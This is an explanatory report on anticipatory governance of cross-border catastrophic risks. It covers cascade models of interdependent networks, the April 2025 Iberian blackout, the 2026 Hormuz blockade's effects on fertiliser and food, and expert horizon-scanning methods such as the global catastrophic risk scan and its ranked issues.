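# Anticipatory governance of catastrophic risks that cascade across borders: principles, tools and limits

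## What anticipatory governance is and which risks it is meant for

Anticipatory governance is the organised capacity to foresee threats and act on them early enough to change the outcome. The idea took shape in the 2000s among scholars of new technology and people who had worked in the United States government. Researchers have since applied it to climate policy and the study of global catastrophic risks.

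Anticipatory governance responds to a weakness in how institutions usually learn. They tend to learn from accidents, as when a bridge falls, engineers find out why, and the building code changes. This works reasonably well when accidents are fairly frequent and a society can absorb them. But it gives no guidance on an event that has never happened, and it cannot work for one that leaves nobody alive to investigate. Rare events also give people little experience to learn from. Most people who operate a nuclear plant or an electrical grid will never live through a severe failure, according to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*.

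Covid-19 was a mild example of a disaster that governments were warned about but did not adequately plan for. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, recall that experts had warned of coronavirus pandemics ever since SARS, the outbreak of a related virus in 2003. Many governments had pandemic plans, but these dealt narrowly with influenza. New Zealand's decision makers had not considered border closure or managed quarantine, the measures they ended up relying on. Governments had no arrangement for turning the warnings into a plan, so Boyd and Wilson propose a dedicated national body for extreme risks.

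### Two origins

The term "anticipatory governance" hardly appears before 2001, according to Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, though the futurist Alvin Toffler's "anticipatory democracy" was a precursor. Guston worked at an Arizona State University centre that studied the social effects of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. A 2003 US law had called for such research when most of the technology's promised uses did not yet exist. Guston defined anticipatory governance as a capacity, spread throughout society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible".

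Anticipation in this sense means preparing for possible events rather than predicting them, as people do in a fire drill. Guston traces the word to Latin roots meaning to take something in beforehand, and links it to "capacity".

The centre built this capacity through three activities. Foresight meant writing several plausible futures for people to debate and having working scientists remove the technical mistakes. Engagement meant presenting such futures to the public, most ambitiously in 2008, when lay citizens at six sites across the United States deliberated on nanotechnology and human enhancement. Integration meant placing social scientists in laboratories to work alongside the researchers. Guston insists that the three must run together, since the public needs futures to discuss and researchers need to know what the public values. He reports that one workshop led a team building an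 early-diagnosis device to change the focus of its research. This is the centre's own account, and the result it describes is much smaller than averting a disaster.

The other origin of anticipatory governance is in government. Fuerth (2009), in *Foresight and anticipatory governance*, drew on his years as national security adviser to Al Gore, the US vice president. Near the end of that time, the two men compiled a list of largely non-military threats, including new pandemic diseases, networked terrorism and environmental breakdown. Fuerth complained that the White House improvised from one crisis to the next even though the government had foresight available. The National Intelligence Council, which advises the US intelligence agencies, had for years published long-range forecasts that drew on hundreds of scholars, but they seemed to make little impression on officials.

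Fuerth therefore defined anticipatory governance as a system of institutions, rules and norms for using foresight to reduce risk and to respond to events early. The system has four parts: a source of foresight, a network that feeds it into policy, feedback on how policies perform, and a working culture open to unwelcome possibilities. Feedback is the most concrete part. Every policy sent to the president for approval would include a list of data to watch, performance indicators fixed beforehand, and a schedule of independent audits. *Anticipatory Governance* (2011), a later summary from Fuerth's own Forward Engagement project, adds that budgets, now set by department, should be set by mission.

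The two versions differ over who should anticipate and what they should anticipate. Guston wants society at large, including laboratories and lay citizens, to anticipate the effects of a technology while it is still being developed. Fuerth is concerned with officials facing any large and complicated threat, and he counts foresight as successful when it changes a decision at the top. Neither version was designed for catastrophes that spread from country to country. Fuerth thought anticipatory governance was needed at every scale, but called the global scale "truly unknown territory". Writing during a financial crisis that most experts had not predicted, he also asked what foresight could offer "beyond the axiom that one should always expect to be surprised". The evidence from 2009 did not settle that question.

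Anticipatory governance is easily confused with adaptive governance, which Boyd, Nykvist and colleagues (2015) describe in *Anticipatory governance for social-ecological resilience* as flexible response to environmental crises. Anticipatory governance starts earlier. Planners work through a range of possible futures, prepare strategies for them, and then watch for signs that one of them is arriving.

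### Four ways of treating the future

Later writers broadened the term further. Muiderman (2022), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Sustainable Futures*, reviewed 144 articles and found four distinct approaches that go by this name. They are ideal types, and real projects mix them. A low-lying coastal city can illustrate all four.

Planners who think in probable futures would estimate the odds of various sea levels from past trends and design defences to cut the risk. Fuerth's version of anticipatory governance takes this approach. Those who think in plausible futures would decline to rank the possibilities and build up the city's ability to cope with any of them, which is closer to Guston's version. A pluralistic approach would bring residents together to imagine quite different cities, perhaps one that had moved inland, and organise them to create one. The last approach, which Muiderman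 calls performative, treats every picture of the future as a political act in the present. Its adherents would ask who gains when the council adopts the engineers' forecast and not the fishermen's.

These differences have practical effects. In case studies from several regions, Muiderman found that projects usually began with a mixture of approaches but produced rather technocratic policies that relied on prediction. Relying on prediction is a handicap for unprecedented catastrophes, because the probable-futures approach depends the most on past patterns. However, the review covered climate and sustainability, and Muiderman excluded articles on subjects such as health and security, where much of the thinking about catastrophe takes place.

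### The kinds of risk

A global catastrophic risk is a possible event or process that could kill a large share of humanity or disable the systems it depends on. One example is a virus that spreads as easily as a cold and kills a large part of those it infects. The threshold for "a large share" is a convention. Boyd and Wilson set the line at deaths of 10% of the population or trillions of dollars of damage, and other authors set the share of deaths as high as 25%. The dollar threshold looks too low, because Covid-19 would meet it despite killing well under 1% of humanity. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, count Covid-19 only as one of the closest recent events to such a catastrophe.

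An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. Survivors of a global catastrophe might rebuild, but humanity could not recover from an existential one. A large enough asteroid is the standard example, and some authors also include a permanent worldwide dictatorship. Research on global catastrophic and existential risks is young and small. Jehn and colleagues counted about ten publications in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023.

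Three further terms describe how harm travels, whatever its size.

- A transboundary risk has causes or effects that cross national borders, so that no single government can manage it. A factory in one country fouls a river, and a town in the next country drinks from it.
- A cascade is a chain in which one failure causes further failures in connected systems. The power goes out, so the petrol pumps stop, so the delivery vans stay in the yard and the shop runs out of bread.
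- Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system breaks down, as opposed to one of its parts. When one bank fails, its customers suffer. When depositors run on every bank at once, wages and payments stop for everybody.

A single event can fit several of these descriptions. Suppose a huge volcanic eruption dims the sun and ruins harvests. Exporting countries ban grain sales to protect their own people, importing countries go hungry, and the world food trade breaks down. Although the eruption happened in one place, much of the damage spread through trade links between countries.

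### From expected loss to deep uncertainty

The standard way to compare risks is expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do:

$$\text{expected loss} = p \times D$$

If a house worth €300,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in a given year, the expected loss is €300 a year, which is roughly what an insurer must charge before adding its own costs. Similarly, if a hypothetical catastrophe would kill 10% of eight billion people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any year, the expected loss is 800 million × 1/10,000, or 80,000 deaths a year. In nearly every year the death toll is zero, so a ministry that budgets from recent experience will spend nothing on it.

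This calculation of expected damage is useful but less reliable than it looks. An insurer covers thousands of houses, so its losses come close to the average, but humanity has no such pool of cases. Boyd and Wilson add that the usual safety rule of reducing a risk as far as is reasonably practical may not go far enough where there are no second chances. The damage term also combines several factors. Jehn and colleagues report that some researchers prefer to split risk into the hazard itself, people's exposure to it, their vulnerability and their response. This split shows which parts of a risk a government could change. For example, it can store food even though it cannot prevent a volcanic eruption.

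The invented catastrophe would cause 800,000 expected deaths a year if its annual probability were 1 in 1,000, but 8,000 if it were 1 in 100,000. With no past cases to count, there may be no good way to choose between these probabilities. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished "risk", which people can calculate, from "uncertainty", which they cannot. By his definition, the chance of a war between nuclear powers is a matter of uncertainty, unlike the odds at roulette.

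*Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) proposes a graded scale of uncertainty rather than a single dividing line. Its end points are determinism, in which everything is known exactly, and total ignorance, in which people do not even know what they do not know. Disease can illustrate the three grades in between.

| Level | What analysts have | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical uncertainty | A trusted model and usable probabilities | Deaths from seasonal flu next winter |
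| Scenario uncertainty | A range of plausible outcomes without probabilities | The course of a new flu strain that has just begun to spread between people |
| Recognised ignorance | Neither the mechanism nor the statistics, and a weak basis even for scenarios | The effects of releasing an engineered organism unlike anything in nature |

Walker and colleagues warn against treating everything as if it belonged in the top row. Error bars around an estimate are meaningful only if the model behind them is roughly right. Research can reduce some ignorance but not all of it, and new findings can make people less certain by showing that a process is more complicated than anyone had thought. Waiting for better evidence is therefore sound advice only in some cases.

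Deep uncertainty is now the common name for the lower part of this scale, where experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. It calls for a different kind of plan, which Walker and colleagues illustrate with a borrowed comparison between two expeditions. Captain Cook could chart a course around the globe years in advance. Lewis and Clark were crossing a part of North America that their maps left blank. They knew that they would meet forks in the road but not where, so they had to plan for choosing along the way.

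### The Collingridge dilemma

Planning along the way has its own problem, because people have fewer choices as time passes. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this in 1980. Early on, people can still control a technology but know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). With cars, for example, people had already built cities around roads by the time they understood what exhaust fumes did to lungs.

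People have controlled some technologies well, although the dilemma, taken strictly, implies that nobody can. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes three kinds of case in which control has tended to work. First, new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new factory process, for example, may emit a pollutant that regulators already know how to handle. Second, some risks come from scientific research itself rather than from a technology that people deploy later. Third, some industries build in caution from the start. Civil aviation uses multiple backups and standard designs, and routinely investigates small failures before they grow into large ones, and its fatal accidents have declined for decades.

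It is doubtful how far that comfort extends to global catastrophes. Even by the article's account, regulation usually lags and then catches up, which counts as success only if the harm holds off until then. Cascades make waiting more dangerous. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in a widely used automated stock-trading tool. Regulators who act early have little information, but once losses are spreading from firm to firm, even full information may no longer help. Collingridge expected late control to be expensive, but in a fast cascade it may be impossible.

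*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) sets out two ways to ease the dilemma: keeping regulation flexible enough to change with the evidence, and exploring possible futures early to gain knowledge sooner. Anticipatory governance tries to do both. Collingridge himself leaned towards flexibility. He advised keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate mistakes, and preferring many small units to a few that are too big to abandon. Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected much of this advice.

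### The tasks in order

In practice, anticipatory governance is a chain of connected tasks, which a new disease can illustrate. Someone has to detect the threat, perhaps from a cluster of unusual pneumonias at one hospital. Analysts estimate how bad it could get, with little or no record to go on. Ministers choose a policy although their advisers disagree about the odds. They may have to restrict a suspect activity, such as a trade in live animals, before anyone has proved that it does harm. Ideally they have already agreed on a trigger, a measurable threshold at which a stated action follows, so that they don't have to start the debate at the height of the crisis. Even identifying the virus in the first week achieves very little if nobody has agreed what must be done in response. Hospitals and suppliers prepare for the damage, which may look much the same whatever caused it. Officials revise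 the rules as evidence comes in. Because travellers carry the infection abroad, governments also have to cooperate, including those that distrust each other.

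## How failures spread between systems and countries

A virus crosses a border inside a traveller, but blackouts and food shortages usually spread when one system stops supplying something that another needs. Power stations, for example, need computers to control them, and those computers run on electricity. When two systems depend on each other like this, damage can spread back to the system that failed first, and a fairly small failure may disable both.

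### Two networks that need each other

In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) built a simple model of how failures spread between systems. It has two networks, which can stand for power stations (network A) and the computers that control them (network B). Both have the same large number of nodes, joined by random links, with an average of k links per node. Each station is paired with one computer, and the two depend on each other.

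A node works only if its partner works and it still has a path to the core, the one large connected cluster in its network. A node cut off from the core counts as failed even if it is undamaged.

The cascade begins when some stations fail at random. Their loss cuts other stations off from the core, so those fail too. Each failed station shuts down its computer, which cuts more computers off from the core of network B. Those computers fail and shut down their stations, and failures keep spreading between the two networks until nothing more fails or no core remains.

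Let p be the share of nodes that survive the first failure, and P the share of all nodes that belong to the core at the end. For a single network with no partner, the two are related by

$$P = p\,(1 - e^{-kP})$$

A node in the core must have survived, which has probability p, and must link to at least one other core node. With random links, the chance of having no such link is $e^{-kP}$. The core shrinks smoothly as p falls and disappears at p = 1/k, where a node has on average only one surviving neighbour.

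For two interdependent networks, the node's partner must also have a link to the core of its own network, so the second factor appears twice:

$$P = p\,(1 - e^{-kP})^2$$

The square changes the outcome because, when P is small, it makes the right-hand side roughly $pk^2P^2$, which shrinks much faster than P does. A small core therefore cannot survive. The smallest core that can survive contains 1.2564/k of all nodes and occurs when p = 2.4554/k. If any more nodes fail, the core drops to zero.

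With four links per node, the two equations give these results:

| Nodes that fail at first | Core of a single network | Core of two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The single network keeps at least a small core until 75% of its nodes have been removed. The pair collapses at about 39%, and just before that its core still contains about 31% of the nodes.

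The collapse slows partway through before speeding up again. Suppose that 40% of the stations fail, just past the threshold. After the first round the core contains 53% of the original nodes, and the next four rounds cut it to 43%, 39%, 36% and 34%. By the eighth round it is losing only about 1.4 percentage points at a time, and an operator might reasonably think the worst was over. Then the losses grow again, and the core disappears in the fifteenth round. Zhou, Bashan and colleagues (2018) explain the slowdown in *Simultaneous first and second order percolation transitions in interdependent networks*. During it, each failure causes about one more on average, while the accumulating losses slowly weaken both networks. Close to the threshold, whether the cascade stops at this stage or destroys everything depends on chance.

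Buldyrev and colleagues also found that highly connected hubs, which help a single network withstand random failures, make a pair of interdependent networks more fragile for the same average number of links. In a single network with a few hubs, such as the world's airports, most random failures hit minor nodes. When two networks depend on each other, a hub in one may depend on a node in the other that has only one or two links and is easily lost.

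Among other simplifications, the model assumes that every node needs a partner, whereas many control centres have emergency generators. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reviews a version in which only some nodes depend on the other network. The collapse was still abrupt when 80% of nodes were dependent, but when only 10% were, the core shrank gradually, as in a single network.

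The original model also has no geography. *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Lattice Networks* (Li, Bashan and colleagues, 2012) puts both networks on a square grid, links each node to its four nearest neighbours, and varies how far away its partner in the other network can be. The system withstood the loss of about 41% of its nodes when partners were in the same spot, 32% when they could be anywhere on the grid, and only 26% when they could be up to about eight grid steps away. At that middle distance, a hole of failed nodes in one network knocks out partners just beyond its edge, so the hole keeps growing. *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin, 2023) adds that under some conditions a hole above a certain size will spread across an entire system of any size.

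The model also leaves out repair, so a failed node stays failed. This matters much more in a cascade that lasts a year than in one that lasts a minute.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to real infrastructure. Havlin and colleagues illustrate the model with Italy's nationwide blackout of 2003, but their map simply assigns each server to the nearest power station. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test the theory on real infrastructure, since researchers cannot control it. They tested it instead on two layers of superconducting material that could heat each other. Each layer alone lost its superconductivity gradually as the temperature rose, but together they lost it abruptly. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't show that a national grid will fail at 39%. The thresholds are best read as a warning that damage can stop being proportional to its cause.

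### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025 the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. It was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first to result from excessive voltage, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of companies that run Europe's high-voltage grids.

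Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth between equipment and lines without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises voltage. Power plants and devices called shunt reactors can lower the voltage by absorbing it. Spain had too little capacity to absorb reactive power that day, and much of that capacity responded too slowly.

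Between 12:03 and 12:22, power on the grid oscillated in two episodes. Operators in Spain and France calmed the oscillations by reducing exports to France and switching more lines on, as their joint protocol required. These measures also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Operators had disconnected some shunt reactors during the oscillations, when voltage was low, and had to reconnect them manually.

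The timings of what followed come mainly from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the panel's findings.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to climb at many points in Spain. Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts (MW) and so absorb less reactive power |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
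| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic systems start cutting off customers |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France shuts down and the grid collapses |

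Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage at the others. Protective equipment then switched off more plants as they reached their voltage limits. Portugal had no disconnections until 12:33:18, and its grid collapsed six seconds later.

Unlike failures in the network model, this one spread through voltage within one grid and did not need a second network. A second network did matter during the recovery, when telephone links failed at local distributors and power plants and slowed the return of the electricity those links needed. Several attempts to restart parts of Spain from local plants also failed, and neighbouring areas had to supply those parts with power. Portugal's transmission grid was fully back at 00:22 the next morning and Spain's at about 04:00, roughly 12 and 15 and a half hours after the collapse.

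The panel concluded that no single cause was sufficient. Spanish rules required renewable plants to absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Several conventional plants absorbed less than they should have. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 elsewhere in Europe, even though some plants were only required to stay connected up to 435. Large numbers of rooftop solar panels shut off automatically, and the grid operators could not see this happening.

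In the panel's simulations, a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More heavy spinning generators, whose momentum steadies a grid, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid. This makes it hard to blame the blackout on wind and solar power alone. The way those plants operated contributed, but so did the poor performance of conventional plants.

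### From a closed strait to a harvest

Trade spreads failures over months. In late February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which responded by blocking the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. Before the blockade, a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas passed through the strait (Tan, 2026, *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists*). Almost a third of the supply of urea, the most common nitrogen fertiliser, and about half of the sulphur also passed through it (Rahman, 2026, *Hormuz Blockade*).

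A June agreement to end the war broke down, and Iran resumed its attacks on ships. In early December, visible crossings of the Strait of Hormuz were at 6% of the pre-war average of about 138 ships a day, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026). This count misses the many tankers that now sail with their tracking signals off. Strategic Energy Map's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026) estimates that in early October crude exports through the strait were only about 40% below normal, while tracked tanker traffic was down by 99%.

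Fertiliser connects the strait to food supplies. Factories make urea fertiliser from natural gas, and they use sulphur to make the acid that turns phosphate rock into fertiliser. A phosphate plant thousands of kilometres from the Gulf may have to cut production because a shipment of sulphur did not arrive, even if it has its own rock and workers. Farmers then pay more for fertiliser or use less, and food production falls only at the next harvest.

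Export bans can make a grain shortage much worse, even though each ban is understandable from the point of view of the government that imposes it. Suppose the world grows 100 million tonnes of a grain and exports 25 million. If harvests in the exporting countries fall by 5 million tonnes and their governments keep supplies at home unchanged, exports drop to 20 million. A 5% fall in the world's harvest has then cut the amount importing countries can buy by 20%.

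A market has time to adjust, unlike a collapsing grid. *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* (2026), from the food policy research institute IFPRI, reports that nitrogen fertiliser prices were returning to pre-war levels by September even though the strait was still closed. Phosphate remained scarce and expensive because of a sulphur shortage. Prices are an imperfect measure of recovery, though, because they also fall when poor farmers stop buying.

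The shortage's effect on people's food is less clear. Crop prices hit a three-year high in July, but *Hormuz Closure And Black Sea Attacks Drive Crop Prices To Three-Year High* (Prior, 2026) also attributes the rise to extreme weather and attacks in the Black Sea. *UN urges US, Iran to allow fertiliser shipments through Strait of Hormuz* (Gulf News, 2026) reports a senior UN official's warning that fertiliser shortages could push 45 million people into severe food insecurity. That figure is a projection, and it accompanied an appeal to let the shipments through.

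### Why cascades are hard to govern

No one in Spain was responsible for the whole chain of events. The transmission operator managed the high-voltage grid, local distributors ran the lower-voltage lines, private companies owned the plants, and a regulator wrote the rules, which set no financial penalty for plants that absorbed too little reactive power. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) records that even after the blackout, the investigating panel struggled to get good data from several Spanish companies. The panel's recommendations are voluntary, and its mandate does not include checking whether anyone follows them. This is worrying because the panel found very similar root causes in a 2024 grid failure in southeast Europe, and its first step was to amend two recommendations from that earlier investigation.

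When a crisis spreads across borders, the governments that can stop it may not be the ones whose people would suffer. The UN has a plan for moving fertiliser through Hormuz, but it needs the consent of the United States and Iran. The official in charge told Wongcha-um and Ghoshal (2026), in *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis*, that parts of Asia and Africa would face a food crisis if the two countries failed to agree.

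Safeguards that make sense locally can also help a cascade spread. A relay that disconnects a solar plant at high voltage protects the plant's equipment but shifts the voltage problem to its neighbours. At least ten of the disconnections in Spain broke the applicable rules, according to the trade site Digital Substation, and better compliance would have helped. But the system that automatically cuts off customers worked as designed and still could not stop the collapse, because engineers had designed it for a shortage of power. When voltage is already too high, cutting off customers reduces the load on the lines and tends to raise the voltage further.

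The links to France disconnected fast enough to keep the Iberian blackout from spreading across the continent, as heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* notes. This is why the ability to separate systems is a standard remedy, along with reserves and spare capacity.

The usual estimates of damage are also too low when failures cascade. That morning the Spanish grid met the industry's normal safety test, which requires the system to survive the loss of any one component. The failure of the Granada transformer disconnected 355 MW. Within half a minute, Spain and Portugal had lost about 31,500 MW of demand, nearly 90 times as much. The transformer did not cause all of that on its own, but a risk assessment that considered its failure in isolation would have rated it as minor.

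Experience with smaller failures can mislead in the same way. In the network model with four links per node, the core of the interdependent pair starts at about 96% of the nodes, and each of the first three removals of 10% of the nodes shrinks it by 12 to 15 percentage points. An analyst who extended that trend would expect about 40% of the nodes to be working after the fourth removal, but none would be.

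The likely mistake over the Strait of Hormuz was to count lost oil and overlook lost fertiliser. Public discussion of the strait was almost always about oil, according to *How the Strait of Hormuz Crisis Is Threatening Global Food Security* (2026), a bulletin that IFDC, a fertiliser development centre, published four months into the closure. A government that measured its exposure by its oil imports could have filled its fuel reserves and still had no plan for the planting season.

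## Finding threats early: horizon scanning and statistical warning signs

A government can prepare to lose its fertiliser supply only if someone has noticed that the supply passes through a strait. Horizon scanning is a structured search for early signs of threats and opportunities that are not yet widely recognised. It depends on the judgement of people who know different parts of the world well. When a system such as an ocean or a lake is measured regularly, researchers can also search the data for statistical signs that it is losing stability.

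### Open searches and fixed lists

An exploratory scan begins with an open question, such as which neglected developments could contribute to a global catastrophe. Monitoring follows a known issue, as when a laboratory counts influenza cases every week or an observatory tracks asteroids. Monitoring is more precise because people know what to measure, but it cannot find a threat that nobody has identified.

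Official lists of catastrophic risks tend to be short. Jehn's *What could go wrong?* (2025), a review of catastrophe lists, reports that when Boyd and Wilson searched the UN's digital library, nuclear war made up 69% of the explicit mentions of existential risk, and AI and synthetic biology received very little attention.

Some expert surveys resemble horizon scans but rate a fixed list of risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers recruited 272 experts to rate AI risks over the five years to September 2030, and 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, so they could express uncertainty. But the researchers had to define the levels beforehand. They first set the floor for a "catastrophic" financial loss at $10 billion, but a pilot showed that this was too low because estimates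 of current damage already exceeded it. They raised the floor to $100 billion but left the level below unchanged, so a loss of $50 billion does not belong to any level.

The European Union's strategy network, ESPAS, has run an exploratory scan since 2022 to find issues that look marginal now but could become important. *Horizon Scanning*, the eighth report in the series, lists 15 "signals of change". Policymakers picked out three of them as potentially the most consequential.

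### How a scan works

William Sutherland, a conservation biologist at Cambridge, has led a yearly scan of threats and opportunities for wildlife since 2009, and groups in other fields have adapted the procedure. The procedure is a form of the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s to collect expert opinion in repeated anonymous rounds.

The organisers first invite a few dozen people from different disciplines, countries and kinds of employer, and ask them to canvass their colleagues. This guards against shared blind spots, since a group of oceanographers will mostly identify threats in the ocean. The choice of people probably matters more than the later rounds, which can only sort the threats these people suggest.

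Each participant then writes short descriptions of a few issues, with evidence, before the group meets. Writing separately prevents the first confident speaker from setting the agenda, as tends to happen in an ordinary meeting.

Next, everyone scores the full list in private. In the conservation scans, the scale runs from 1 to 1,000, and an issue gets a high score only if it is both little known and potentially serious. Because the scores are anonymous, a junior researcher can mark down a professor's favourite idea. Organisers also send out the list in different orders, so that the same issues do not always come last, when scorers are tired.

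They convert the scores into ranks to give each scorer the same weight, because people use scales differently. Suppose one scorer gives issue A 900 points and issue B 100, while two others give A 480 and B 520. A averages 620 and B 380, although two of the three scorers prefer B.

The group then discusses a shortlist, usually about twice as long as the final list. Before the meeting, organisers ask a couple of people other than the proposer, preferably from outside the field, to check whether each issue is new and whether the evidence supports the alarm. This guards against proposers overselling their issues, and it can rescue an issue that scored badly because few people understood it.

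Discussion brings back the social pressure that private scoring removed, so participants score the shortlist again in private. The top 15 or 20 issues form the published list. The cut-off is a convention, and the issue just below it may be almost as important as the one just above.

Scans of this kind are meant to find issues that few people have noticed, but participants choose among them by something close to a majority vote. If two people out of thirty know about a serious threat, their scores barely move its median rank. They have to persuade the others in the discussion, which they can do only if the issue survives the first round.

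This is less of a problem in scans of a single field, because the participants share more knowledge. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues scanned biological engineering in 2017 and cut 70 candidate issues to 20. A follow-up in 2020, led by Luke Kemp, drew on 38 participants from a wider range of countries and again produced 20. The 2020 list included malicious uses of chemicals that act on the brain, and the use in agriculture of gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. Specific issues like these are easier to follow up than broad ones. But bioengineers are not well placed to see how an engineered pathogen would affect shipping or grain prices.

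### The scan of global catastrophic risks

In 2024, Sutherland and Giuseppe Dal Prá of the Odyssean Institute led a single scan across all fields, which the journal *One Earth* published in November 2026. Jehn, who took part, reports that 32 scientists submitted 96 issues they thought were being overlooked, and that the group narrowed these to the 15 that most of them considered most important. Another participant, Roger Cremades (2026), explains that the group looked for emerging or neglected contributors to global catastrophic risks. Many of the entries are therefore conditions that would make a catastrophe more likely or harder to manage.

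| Rank | Issue | How it could contribute to a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI in nuclear weapons systems | Faster decisions with less human oversight, and new openings for cyberattack, could lead to an accidental launch |
| 2 | State capacity deficits | Debt, distrust and instability leave governments less able to respond |
| 3 | Cascading failures of food systems | A crop failure or war sets off further failures in economies and health |
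| 4 | Climate-driven displacement | Mass movements of people interact with conflict and hunger |
| 5 | Unclear future of the ocean carbon sink | The ocean may absorb less carbon dioxide and heat, which would speed up warming |
| 6 | Declining epistemic robustness | Societies become worse at working out what is true, and so at coordinating |
| 7 | Supercharged surveillance states | Facial recognition and similar tools entrench regimes and leave citizens less able to respond to a crisis |
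| 8 | AI in bioengineering arms races | More people gain the means to develop biological weapons |
| 9 | Collapse of the truth in the age of AI | Generated falsehoods make real threats harder to recognise |
| 10 | Collisions in Earth's orbit | Debris from each collision causes more, until low orbit is unusable |
| 11 | Collapse of trade networks | The destruction of key hubs leads to export bans and conflict over resources |
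| 12 | Radicalisation driven by ecological damage | Environmental threats push people towards authoritarian politics, which makes the damage harder to repair |
| 13 | Large-scale heat stress | At 2–3°C of warming, extreme heat affects much of the tropics for large parts of the year |
| 14 | Autonomous weapons without adequate oversight | The line between war and peace blurs, and conflicts escalate by accident |
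| 15 | Termination shock | Solar geoengineering, which cools the planet by reflecting sunlight, stops suddenly and rapid warming follows |

Cremades counts five issues that centre on AI and six that centre on climate change. The AI issues seem to be those ranked 1, 7, 8, 9 and 14. The climate group clearly includes 4, 5, 12, 13 and 15, and the sixth is most likely the failure of food systems. Nearly all 15 issues depend on whether institutions have the capacity and legitimacy to respond, and several lead to the food system. Cremades concludes that governments would do better to work on shared drivers, such as weak state capacity, than to take on threats one at a time. This advice is sensible and fits what is known about cascades, but the scan links issues by grouping them into common categories, which does not show how strongly one problem drives another.

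Some of these issues were probably not very neglected. The World Economic Forum surveyed about 900 experts for its 2025 risk report, and Jehn notes that they named misinformation as the most severe risk for the next two years and extreme weather for the next ten, so the sixth, ninth and thirteenth entries can hardly have been overlooked. Choosing the final issues by importance probably favoured those that many participants already worried about.

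Other groups have put completeness first. Jehn describes a study by Tähtinen and colleagues that used 1,714 documents and 54 interviews to identify 153 possible crises, from government overthrow to failing broadband. The list leaves out very little, but a minister would have to set priorities before acting on it. The UN's disaster risk office started from 302 catalogued hazards and selected ten that could escalate into global catastrophes. This shorter list is more manageable, but searching an existing catalogue will not find hazards its compilers missed.

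The scan's results took two years to reach a journal. A preprint with the same 15 issues in the same order had been available since 2024, but anyone who waited for the reviewed article received a 2024 view of AI near the end of 2026. Cremades points out that several issues have since moved "from horizon to headlines", including record heat, autonomous weapons in active conflicts and closed chokepoints that threaten trade in food and fertiliser. The blockade of the Strait of Hormuz does resemble the eleventh entry. However, Cremades took part in the scan and is picking out its successes, and armies were already using increasingly autonomous drones when it took place.

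### How scans have held up

A better test is to check every item on an old list. *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) traced how each of the 15 topics in the 2009 conservation scan had developed in the scientific literature and the news media. Five topics appeared to have had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects, and three had not emerged.

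Eleven of the 15 topics, or 73%, therefore had at least moderate effects. That is a respectable result for a list of poorly known issues. However, Sutherland was reviewing his own scan, and attention in journals and newspapers is only a rough measure of real effects. There was also no comparison group, so nobody knows whether 15 topics taken from the conservation magazines of 2009 would have done as well.

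The review can count false alarms because it starts from the list. For the same reason it cannot count misses. If m important issues arose during the decade without having been on the list, the share that the scan caught is

$$\frac{11}{11+m}$$

If the scan missed four important issues, it caught 73% of what mattered, and if it missed 40, it caught 22%. The review's findings would be the same in both cases. To estimate the number missed, someone who had not seen the scan's list would have to compile the decade's important developments and then check how many of them the scanners had named. Keeping the rejected submissions would also help, because they would show whether participants had overlooked an issue or had proposed it and voted it down.

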